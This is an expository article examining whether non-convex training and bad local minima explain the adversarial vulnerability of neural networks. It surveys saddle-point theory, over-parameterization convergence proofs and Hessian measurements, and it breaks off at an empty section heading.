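# Non-convex training, local minima and the adversarial vulnerability of neural networks

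## The claim that non-convex training leaves networks open to attack

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of machine-learning models to give wrong answers when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described it in deep networks for image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same to a person but that the network got wrong. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One proposed explanation is that networks are vulnerable because training ends at a poor solution. Training searches for the lowest point of a function that can have many separate valleys, and the search may end at a higher point.

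### Training and convexity

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network computes the label in layers. Much of the theory concerns a small case, the two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of $m$ units and one output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\max(0,\;u_j\cdot x)$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its weights $u_j$, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output layer combines the results into a score, a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_j$, and the sign of the score determines which of two labels the network assigns. Deep networks stack many layers of such hidden units. The symbol $\theta$ denotes all the weights of a network.

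The loss $\ell(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of this loss over the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights a small distance the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

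Whether this can go wrong depends on the shape of $L$. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For all weights $\theta_1,\theta_2$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$L(t\theta_1+(1-t)\theta_2)\;\le\;t\,L(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,L(\theta_2).$$

A local minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the training loss, and a global minimum is one with the lowest attainable loss. For a convex function, every local minimum is also global. Suppose $\theta_1$ were a local minimum and some distant $\theta_2$ had a lower loss. The convexity inequality would then put the loss below $L(\theta_1)$ all along the line towards $\theta_2$, even arbitrarily close to $\theta_1$, so $\theta_1$ could not be a local minimum. Non-convex functions can have bad local minima, whose loss is well above the lowest attainable, and saddle points, where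 the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions.

Logistic regression has a convex training loss. With score $w\cdot x+b$ and labels $+1$ and $-1$, its loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$, a convex function of something linear in the weights. A two-layer network loses this property, even with a single hidden unit. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) observe in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that multiplying a unit's outer weight by a positive number and dividing its inner weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a unit with outer weight $\alpha$ and inner weight $u$ is trained on one example, $x=1$ with target 1, using the squared error $(\alpha\max(0,u)-1)^2$. The weights $(\alpha,u)=(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ both fit the example perfectly. At their midpoint, $(1.25,\,1.25)$, the output is 1.5625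 and the loss is about 0.32, but convexity would require a loss of zero.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and margins

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a minimisation. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, find the shortest change $r$, in ordinary Euclidean length, for which the classifier returns $l$ on $x+r$ and $x+r$ is still a valid image. The alternative is to fix the size of the change in advance. In the definition that Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, use, $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example for $(x,y)$ if the classifier gives $\tilde x$ a label other than $y$ and

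$$\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm, because a change that is tiny in every pixel can have a large Euclidean norm.

The robustness margin of a correctly classified input is the smallest change that alters the model's answer:

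$$\rho(x)=\min\{\|r\| : \text{the label of } x+r \text{ differs from the label of } x\}.$$

An attack within budget $\epsilon$ is possible when the margin $\rho(x)$ is at most $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier, the margin is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the label switches. It equals $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$ in the Euclidean norm and $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_1$ in the max norm, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks have no such formula. A successful attack shows only that the margin is at most the size of its perturbation, and a failed attack leaves the margin unknown.

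The standard example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed how the loss changes with each pixel, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raises the loss. That step is about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and the photograph still looks like the same panda to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

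Training and attack therefore use the same formula $\ell(\theta,x,y)$. Training holds the data fixed and varies the weights to descend the weight-space loss, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and varies one input to climb the input-space loss.

### Non-convex in the weights, non-convex in the input, non-linear

"Non-convex" can describe either of these losses, and people often also use it loosely to mean that the score is a non-linear function of the input. These properties are independent enough to separate in small models.

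| Model | Weight-space loss convex? | Input-space loss convex? | Score linear in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-layer network without the ReLU step | no | yes | yes |
| Two-layer ReLU network, hidden weights frozen | yes | not in general | no |
| Two-layer ReLU network, all weights trained | no | not in general | no |

Without the ReLU step, the two-layer network computes a linear function of $x$, but the same calculation with $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ shows that its training loss is still non-convex. If we instead keep the ReLU and freeze the hidden weights, the score is linear in the weights being trained, so the training loss is convex, but the score is still a nonlinear function of the input. The loss can therefore be non-convex in the input. For example, when the score is $\max(0,x)$ and the correct label is $+1$, the logistic loss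 is 0.69 at both $x=-1$ and $x=0$, and 0.31 at $x=1$. The chord between the outer points passes through 0.50 at $x=0$, which is below the graph.

Szegedy and colleagues called a network's output "a highly nonlinear function of its input", and later authors took non-linearity to be the first explanation proposed for adversarial vulnerability. That remark concerns the last column of the table. When Szegedy and colleagues mention non-convexity, they mean that of the loss as a function of the input. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label. They note that this would find the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex, but for networks it finds only an approximation. This non-convexity may leave the attacker with a larger change than necessary, but it has no bearing on where training ends. They tentatively suggested a different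 explanation for the vulnerability, that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every natural input, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They added that they did not understand how often such inputs occur. Goodfellow and colleagues later argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

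1. The training loss of a neural network is non-convex in the weights.
2. For that reason gradient descent ends at a worse solution than the network could have reached.
3. Worse solutions are more fragile, in that their robustness margins are smaller.
4. Therefore the non-convexity of training causes adversarial vulnerability.

The first premise is true, as the one-unit example shows. The trouble is in the word "worse", which the next two premises share.

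If it means "with a higher training loss", the second premise does not follow from the first. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) cites a 1989 result that the loss of a network with a single linear hidden layer is non-convex but has no local minima other than a global minimum, only saddle points. Whether gradient descent gets stuck in a practical network has to be measured. The third premise would also need support, because a low training loss depends only on the score at the training points and does not by itself imply a large margin, which depends on the score between them.

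A classifier with lower loss can be easier to attack, as a one-dimensional example shows. The data are one negative example at $x=-1$ and one positive example at $x=1$. A logistic classifier with score $5x$ has its boundary at 0, a margin of 1 on both points, and an average loss of about 0.0067. A second, with score $200(x-0.95)$, has its boundary at 0.95 and a margin of only 0.05 on the positive example, but its average loss is about 0.00002, roughly one three-hundredth of the first classifier's.

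If "worse" means "less robust", the third premise is true by definition and the argument depends entirely on the second. The second premise then becomes the much more specific claim that more robust solutions exist and that non-convexity keeps training from reaching them.

The conclusion is causal, so it also matters whether non-convex training is supposed to be necessary for fragility, sufficient for it, or only a contributing factor. A fragile model whose training was convex would show that non-convexity is not necessary, though it could still contribute in deep networks, and a robust network trained non-convexly would show that it is not sufficient. The cleanest test would be to train the same architecture on the same dataset twice, once by ordinary gradient descent and once by a method certain to reach the global minimum, and compare margins. For two-layer ReLU networks, convex programs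 can in principle find the global minimum, but Yin and Lesage-Landry note that an exact version would have to list every pattern in which the training data can switch the hidden units on and off, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data.

The closest published argument to this claim is in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019). Nar and colleagues report that earlier work had found support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap to the training points, to be robust when they used radial basis functions, units that respond only near a particular point. That work had attributed the difference from neural networks to non-linearity. Nar and colleagues object that the two kinds of model also differ in how they are trained. Training a support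 vector machine is a convex problem, so the choice of algorithm doesn't affect the resulting classifier. Training a network is non-convex, so the algorithm determines which local optimum the network reaches and therefore where the decision boundary lies. In trained networks, that boundary runs extremely close to the training points.

The contrast is a good reason to examine the optimiser, but it is weaker than it seems. The shallow radial-basis network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was only partly robust, misclassifying 55.4% of the altered digits, though with very low confidence. Convexity alone also does not make the choice of algorithm irrelevant. The support vector machine has a unique best boundary because its objective also penalises the squared length of the weight vector. Without that penalty, logistic regression on separable data can drive the loss towards zero by scaling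 up any separating $w$, so the final direction of the weights depends on the algorithm even though the problem is convex. Nar and colleagues' own theorem about small margins concerns a linear classifier with a convex loss.

Their experiment also suggests that non-convexity is not to blame. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with their own loss, which compares pairs of examples from opposite classes. Both runs reached zero training error, and test accuracy was 93.65% with the first loss and 94.65% with the second. Two strong attacks fooled the first network with small perturbations but needed much larger ones to fool the second. Training was non-convex both times, but the loss differed. The experiment covered only two classes and one architecture, and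 resistance to two attacks does not prove a large margin, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragility is simply a consequence of non-convex training.

### Four readings and what would refute them

On the trapping reading, networks are vulnerable because training stops at bad local minima, and better minima would be robust. Świrszcz and colleagues come closest to this view. They list adversarial examples among the signs that learning does not always work well, then construct small datasets on which gradient descent can converge to a bad local minimum. This shows that such minima exist, but not whether networks that reach them are more vulnerable than networks that reach better ones. A network with small margins and close to the lowest possible training loss would refute the trapping reading. Szegedy and colleagues came close to such a case in the first paper on the subject.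 They trained two small digit classifiers to zero error on the training set, then found slight distortions that reduced their accuracy on that same set to zero.

On the selection reading, training succeeds in fitting the data, but gradient descent reaches a fragile solution. A large network usually has many global minima, some robust and some fragile, and the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach particular solutions among many that fit equally well, leads to fragile ones. Li and Li study a simplified model of image data in which each class has strong features in a few patches of the image and weak, easily disturbed features in many patches. They attribute the existence of both robust and non-robust global minima in this setting to the non-linearity of the data model and the non-convexity of the network, and they prove that ordinary training mainly learns the weak features.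 The selection reading would fail if none of the perfect fits were robust, or if gradient descent already reached the most robust of them. The role of non-convexity must be checked separately, because convex problems can have many solutions too. If gradient descent also reaches fragile solutions in convex problems, its bias explains the fragility without non-convexity.

According to the sharpness reading, a network is fragile because it is in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises quickly as the weights change. This assumes that a network sensitive to changes in its weights is also sensitive to changes in its input. If networks in flat minima had margins as small as those of equally accurate networks in sharp minima, that would be evidence against the sharpness reading.

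The robust-training reading is about the cure. Adversarial training replaces each training example by its worst perturbed version within the budget, which means solving

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|r_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(\theta,\,x_i+r_i,\,y_i).$$

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation and for weights that withstand it, and for a neural network both searches are generally non-convex. The claim is that robust networks exist but this difficulty stops adversarial training from finding them. An early hint of this comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who tried deep networks with strongly non-linear, quadratic units. Every version that could resist perturbation had a high training error under SGD, and they summarized the pattern as "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". This is nearly the reverse of the claim that networks are vulnerable because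 training gets trapped, since the networks that trained well were the fragile ones.

Yin and Lesage-Landry give a recent version of this argument. They freeze a trained two-layer network's outer weights and its pattern of active hidden units, which leaves a convex problem, and solve that problem with a penalty on how fast the output can change with the input. The resulting network is never worse on their objective than the original, and on certain regression datasets it was both more accurate and more robust. The guarantee of a global optimum covers only the restricted problem. Refuting the robust-training reading would require either solving the full problem to a certified global optimum and finding the network no more robust than one from ordinary adversarial training, or proving that no network of the given size can be robust on the data at that budget.

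## Local minima and saddle points in neural network training

One explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that gradient descent gets stuck at a bad local minimum. Whether this happens depends mainly on how large the network is for its task. Small networks do get stuck, and in some experiments most runs do. Large image classifiers usually fit their training data almost perfectly, even though theorists have proved that bad minima exist for very wide networks too.

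### Critical points and the Hessian

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Second derivatives distinguish the kinds of critical point. The Hessian is the square matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along one of them. A small step away from a critical point $\theta^*$, with length $v_i$ along direction $i$, changes the loss by approximately

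$$L(\theta^*+\Delta)-L(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i v_i^2 .$$

If every eigenvalue of the Hessian at $\theta^*$ is positive, the loss rises in every direction and $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point. The number of negative eigenvalues is the index of the critical point. If an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian may not be enough to classify the point, because whether the loss rises or falls along the corresponding eigenvector depends on higher derivatives.

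*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) gives a two-weight example, the loss $(1-vw)^2$ of a linear network with one hidden unit and one training example. At $v=w=0$ the gradient is zero, the loss is 1 and the Hessian has eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$, so the origin is a saddle point. The global minima lie on two separate curves where $vw=1$, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the curves must pass through a point where the loss is 1. The function has no bad local minimum despite this ridge between its two valleys, because its only critical points are the origin and the global minima.

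### Non-convexity from symmetry

Much of the non-convexity of a network's loss comes from symmetries, which are ways to rearrange the weights without changing what the network computes. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output the same for every input. A layer of 20 units has $20!\approx2.4\times10^{18}$ orderings, so a good solution generally has that many equivalent versions.

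Reordering the hidden units of a two-layer network leaves its loss unchanged, so each global minimum has copies that are also global minima. If the loss were convex, the average of these copies would be a global minimum too. But averaging over all orderings makes every hidden unit identical, so the averaged network can represent only what a network with one hidden unit can. When one unit cannot fit the data equally well, the average has a higher loss than the copies, so the loss is not convex.

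Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, as Yin and Lesage-Landry describe, is another symmetry, and it holds in ReLU networks of any depth. Solutions therefore lie on continuous curves of equal loss, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along each curve.

All these copies compute the same function, so they have the same training loss and the same robustness margin at every input. If non-convexity causes fragility, it must do so through solutions that compute different functions.

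### The argument that saddle points outnumber local minima

Neural networks had a reputation for unreliable training in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they were small. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that this reputation helped turn researchers towards methods with convex losses. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Larger networks nevertheless went on to train well in practice, and researchers tried to explain why.

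Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that intuition from low dimensions misleads here. A simple version of their argument uses coin flips. Suppose that at some critical point each of 1,000 eigenvalues is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The critical point is a local minimum only if all of them are positive, which has probability

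$$2^{-1000}\approx10^{-301}.$$

A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability of this would be about one in a thousand with ten eigenvalues. The Hessian has one eigenvalue per weight, and even a small network has more than 1,000 weights, so nearly every critical point would be a saddle point.

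The full argument also accounts for the loss at the critical point. It draws on a result in statistical physics by Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions, which are smooth random surfaces over many dimensions. At a critical point of such a function, the eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the function's value there. When that value is high, a large fraction of the eigenvalues is negative. Closer to the global minimum, the distribution shifts towards positive values until no eigenvalues are negative. This shift changes the chance that all of them are positive. If each of 1,000 eigenvalues were independently positive with probability 0.99, all would be positive about once in 23,000 cases, and with probability 0.999 this would happen 37% of the time. Local minima should therefore be common near the lowest loss and extremely rare far above it.

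Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on scaled-down images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They located critical points with Newton's method, which moves towards critical points of every kind. Points with a higher loss had a larger fraction of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues did not follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero, so the loss surface around these points was nearly flat. Gradient descent slows down on such plateaus and can look as if it has reached a minimum.

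Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the same picture for ReLU networks. The output of such a network is a sum over the active paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it. They assumed that every path receives its own independent random input, although in a real network all paths from one pixel share that pixel's value. They also assumed that each path is active with the same probability regardless of the input, that the network uses a smaller set of distinct weights about equally often, and that the weight vector has a fixed length. The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins.

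Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this energy function lie. As the model grows, critical points with few downward directions (negative eigenvalues of the Hessian) concentrate in a band just above the global minimum, and those above the band are almost all saddle points with many downward directions. Saddle points therefore outnumber local minima over the surface as a whole, but inside the band, where a successful training run would end, local minima are far more common.

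Kawaguchi points out that the assumptions remove both the training labels and the ReLU non-linearity from the simplified loss, so its value is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. The theory therefore can't be used to distinguish datasets that are easy to train on from those on which training gets stuck. Choromanska and colleagues themselves described the assumptions as possibly unrealistic. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) repeated the spin-glass calculation without the restriction to ReLU, and reported that it revealed both strengths and weaknesses of the approach.

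Choromanska and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on the spin-glass theory. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on images of digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Test loss varied a good deal between runs of the smallest networks and much less between runs of the largest. For networks of up to 100 units, they also checked the curvature where training ended, and found either minima or saddle points with about 1% of eigenvalues negative. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so a slightly lower training loss helped less on new data in wider networks.

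### Why counting critical points is not enough

The coin-flip calculation treats the signs of the eigenvalues as independent, which they are not. All of them depend on the same weights and the same data. For the squared error $L=\tfrac12\sum_i(f_i-y_i)^2$, where $f_i$ is the network's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ the target, the Hessian is

$$\sum_i\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\top}+\sum_i(f_i-y_i)\,\nabla^2 f_i .$$

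The first sum never contributes negative curvature. The second can, but each of its terms is proportional to the error on one example. If the network fits every example exactly, the second sum is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, however many weights there are. This agrees with the claim that negative curvature goes with high loss, but the reason is the structure of the loss rather than chance. The formula also accounts for many of the near-zero eigenvalues, because at a perfect fit, the Hessian of a network with one output and more weights than examples has no more non-zero eigenvalues than there are examples.

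A second objection is that gradient descent does not pick critical points at random. Dauphin and colleagues note that it moves away from a saddle point along the directions of negative curvature. With step size $\eta$ and curvature $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, which is greater than 1 when $\lambda_i$ is negative. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of $-1$, a displacement of one millionth grows to 1 in about 145 steps. With a curvature of $-0.01$, this takes about 13,800 steps. Saddle points can therefore delay training for a long time without stopping it permanently. Conversely, bad minima could be rare among critical points and still trap most runs, if descent from typical starting weights led to them.

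### Theorems without bad minima

The best-understood case is deep linear networks, whose loss is non-convex even though their layers have no ReLU step. Kawaguchi proved that, with squared error, every local minimum of such a network's loss is global, at any depth and layer widths, and every other critical point is a saddle point. The theorem assumes that the network has no more outputs than inputs and that the data meet mild conditions, such as inputs that span all input dimensions. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every convex, differentiable loss, given a condition on the widths of the hidden layers, and shows that it can fail for a convex loss that is not differentiable.

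Training can be difficult even when the loss has no bad local minima. Kawaguchi showed that with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddle points. The loss $(1-uvw)^2$ is a simple example. At the origin, all its second derivatives are zero, and the loss falls only when all three weights change, in proportion to the cube of the distance from the origin. Gradient descent that starts near such a point leaves it very slowly.

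Kawaguchi's result for non-linear networks covers only an idealised kind, despite the title of his paper. He assumed that each path through the network is active with a fixed probability, independently of the input, and averaged the output over this randomness. The averaged network is linear, so the linear theorem applies to it. In a real ReLU network, the input determines which units are active, so the theorem does not rule out bad minima in such networks.

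Other theorems follow the course of training instead of classifying every critical point. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights and the squared error. They held the outer weights fixed and trained the inner ones, which is still a non-convex problem. Let $\hat y$ be the vector of the network's outputs on the $n$ training examples and $y$ the vector of targets. For very small steps the outputs change according to

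$$\frac{d\hat y}{dt}=G(t)\,(y-\hat y),$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $G$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both examples. If all eigenvalues of $G$ stay above some positive number, the errors shrink exponentially.

The proof shows that this happens when the network is wide enough. At random starting weights, $G$ is close to a fixed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. In a very wide network, the weights of each hidden unit have to change only slightly to fit the labels, so few units switch on or off for any training example and $G$ stays close to its starting value. With high probability, the squared error at time $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ times the initial error. The labels need only be bounded, so the guarantee also holds for meaningless labels.

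However, the required width grows as $n^6$, which for 1,000 examples means about $10^{18}$ hidden units before any other factors. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves convergence to zero training loss for deep networks but describes the required width as "still very large". *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) shows that SGD reaches 100% training accuracy in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose width is polynomial in the number of layers and examples. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) note that such polynomials could be as large as $n^{24}$, and weaken the condition. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) make the most ambitious claim in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, stating a guarantee that requires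 the number of trainable weights to grow only linearly with the number of examples.

Ding and colleagues doubt that the proofs for very wide networks explain ordinary training. In those proofs, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which practical training behaves differently. The proofs show that gradient descent can reliably reach a global minimum of a non-convex loss, but they don't cover the networks people use.

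### Bad minima, and how often training reaches them

Bad local minima are easy to produce with ReLU. Ding and colleagues give the loss $(1-\max(0,w))^2$, which is zero at $w=1$ but equals 1 for every negative $w$. When $w$ is negative, the unit outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves. Świrszcz and colleagues use the same effect to show that any ReLU network trained for regression has at least one such local minimum, where every unit in a layer outputs zero for every example.

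Bad local minima can also occur without dead units. Świrszcz and colleagues searched for a dataset that would give a bad local minimum to a network with two sigmoid hidden units, which have a smooth S-shaped response instead of a sharp corner. They found this surprisingly hard, and eventually used gradient descent to adjust the data points until a chosen set of weights became a critical point. The network has a local minimum on the resulting dataset of ten points in the plane, with a loss of 0.578 and an accuracy of 40%. All nine Hessian eigenvalues are positive at this minimum. Other weights give the same network a loss of 0.382 and an accuracy of 80% on the same data.

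They also measured how often training succeeds on a dataset of four points, a flattened version of the XOR problem, in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. With two ReLU hidden units, plain gradient descent solved it in 16% of runs. The rate rose to 66% with four units and 86% with seven. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did worse, at 7%, 50% and 69%. Sigmoid networks under plain gradient descent succeeded in 62% of runs with two units and in every run with three or more. How often training got trapped therefore depended on the optimiser, activation function and width, although the loss was non-convex in all these cases.

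Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found that training often got trapped in local minima on a task without such contrived data. A "teacher" network with $k$ ReLU units, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, supplies the target for each input. A "student" network with $n$ units learns to imitate it from normally distributed random inputs. When $n=k$, the student can match the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so there is no finite training set to memorise.

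Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of student and teacher network sizes. Gradient descent only comes close to a critical point, so they used a computer-assisted proof, verifying in exact arithmetic that the gradient at the stopping point was nearly zero and that every eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive. With a bound on the third derivatives, this guarantees a true local minimum very close by. Bad minima became more frequent as the networks grew, but adding units to the student made them much rarer.

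| Units in the teacher | Runs ending in a bad minimum, student of equal size | With one extra unit | With two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none found |

With 20 units in both networks, the figure was 94%. That student has 400 weights, so under the coin-flip argument, a critical point would have a chance of about $4\times10^{-121}$ of being a minimum. Safran and Shamir did not test students with more than 20 units. One extra unit helped less as the teacher grew, which suggests that larger teachers might need more than two extra units.

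Choromanska and colleagues' earlier experiments found that wider networks gave more consistent results on a fixed task. In Safran and Shamir's equal-sized networks, however, the task grows with the student, so the student never has spare capacity. Over-parameterization, the amount by which a network exceeds what its task requires, seems to matter more than absolute size.

Student networks trapped at bad minima still performed fairly well. For $k=20$, their average loss was 0.033, roughly 99% lower than the loss of about 3.4 that a model would have if it always predicted the mean target.

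Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the benefit of extra units. Splitting one unit at any bad minimum into two that point in the same direction and add up to the original leaves the network's function unchanged. Under a technical condition that they checked numerically, however, the split turns the minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss can decrease. They also proved that the loss is strictly convex around every global minimum when student and teacher have the same size, but that with even one extra unit in the student it is not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical global minimum. Extra units thus make training easier even though they remove convexity near the solutions, so the amount of non-convexity is a poor guide to whether a network gets trapped.

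Ding and colleagues showed that widening a network does not always remove bad local minima. This disproved a long-standing theorem that networks with one layer of sigmoid units have no bad local minima if they have at least as many units as examples. With almost any smooth activation function, networks of any depth can have a bad local minimum for some choice of targets, whatever their width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. This holds for almost any set of at least three inputs whose dimension $d$ satisfies $d^2/2+3d/2<N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For activation functions with a straight segment, such as ReLU, almost any targets create a bad local minimum if every hidden layer is wider than the input and there are more than $d+1$ examples.

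The result for smooth activations holds only under narrow conditions. The targets have to fit the inputs so precisely that random targets would almost never qualify, although Ding and colleagues remove this restriction for a single layer of sigmoid units with one-dimensional inputs. For full-sized MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the inequality would require more than 308,000 examples, but the training set has only 60,000. The ReLU result does not have this problem. Neither result conflicts with the proofs that wide networks reach zero loss, because those proofs concern the path that gradient descent takes from random starting weights, and a bad minimum can exist off that path. Ding and colleagues likewise say that their theorem does not mean wide networks are hard to train.

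### Where training stops in practice

Image classifiers with more weights than training examples routinely reach a training error of zero. In a 2016 experiment that Du and colleagues take as their starting point, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels of a training set with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn. Gradient-based training still reached zero training loss. A pattern in the labels therefore cannot be the only reason that training succeeds, since a network with enough spare capacity can fit almost any labels.

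A trained classifier need not be at a minimum. If a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss, so the loss has no lowest point, as with logistic regression on separable data. Świrszcz and colleagues saw something similar in their ten-point problem, where some runs stopped while the weights were still growing towards infinity.

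Large language models are a different case, because they see far more text than they can memorise and the next word is often unpredictable. Their lowest attainable loss is above zero and unknown, so a low loss cannot show in the same way that training has succeeded. Recent work has measured curvature instead. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They are small next to the largest positive eigenvalue, but a point with any negative eigenvalue is not a local minimum. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) also finds negative eigenvalues, and the spectra it reports change little between the halfway point and the end of training. With the Hessian adjusted for the optimiser's own rescaling of the weights, the negative eigenvalues were as large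 as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to a finished model, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. It finds very large negative eigenvalues on a small collection of Wikipedia text. The authors interpret these as a sign that the model has not memorised the text and that steep directions of descent remain. They call the result only indicative because they do not know the model's training data. The loss on this text also differs from the loss OpenAI minimised, so the same steep descent may not have been available during training. Together, the three studies suggest that training of large language models stops because the planned run is over, even though the loss could still fall.

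### Consequences for the trapping reading

The image classifiers that made adversarial examples famous do not fit the explanation that training gets trapped in bad local minima. Szegedy and colleagues, and later Nar and colleagues, found small margins in networks that had reached zero training error. If bad minima were the cause, fragility should fade once a network has enough spare units to avoid them, but in those networks it did not.

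Small or tightly sized networks can get trapped in local minima during training, which could make them less robust than they might have been. None of the studies of trapped networks measured robustness margins, so there is no direct evidence either way. Language models still have directions that would reduce their loss, so someone could blame their vulnerability on unfinished training. That would be a different claim, since these models are not trapped, and it would need evidence that reducing the loss further increases the margins.

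Zero training loss does not determine which function the network computes. Du and colleagues observe that a wide enough two-layer network can reach zero loss by training only the outer weights (a convex problem) or only the inner weights (a non-convex one). Both procedures fit every training example but produce different functions.

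## Robustness of models that have no bad local minima

Small perturbations fool even models that are not stuck at a bad local minimum, so bad minima cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss is vulnerable, although its training problem is convex and therefore has no bad minima. A network with random starting weights is also vulnerable, although it has not been trained to any minimum. For some two-layer networks, a convex program can find a global minimum of the non-convex training loss, but small perturbations still fool the resulting networks. Two-layer networks resist these perturbations much better when the training objective includes the attack.

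### How small changes add up in a linear classifier

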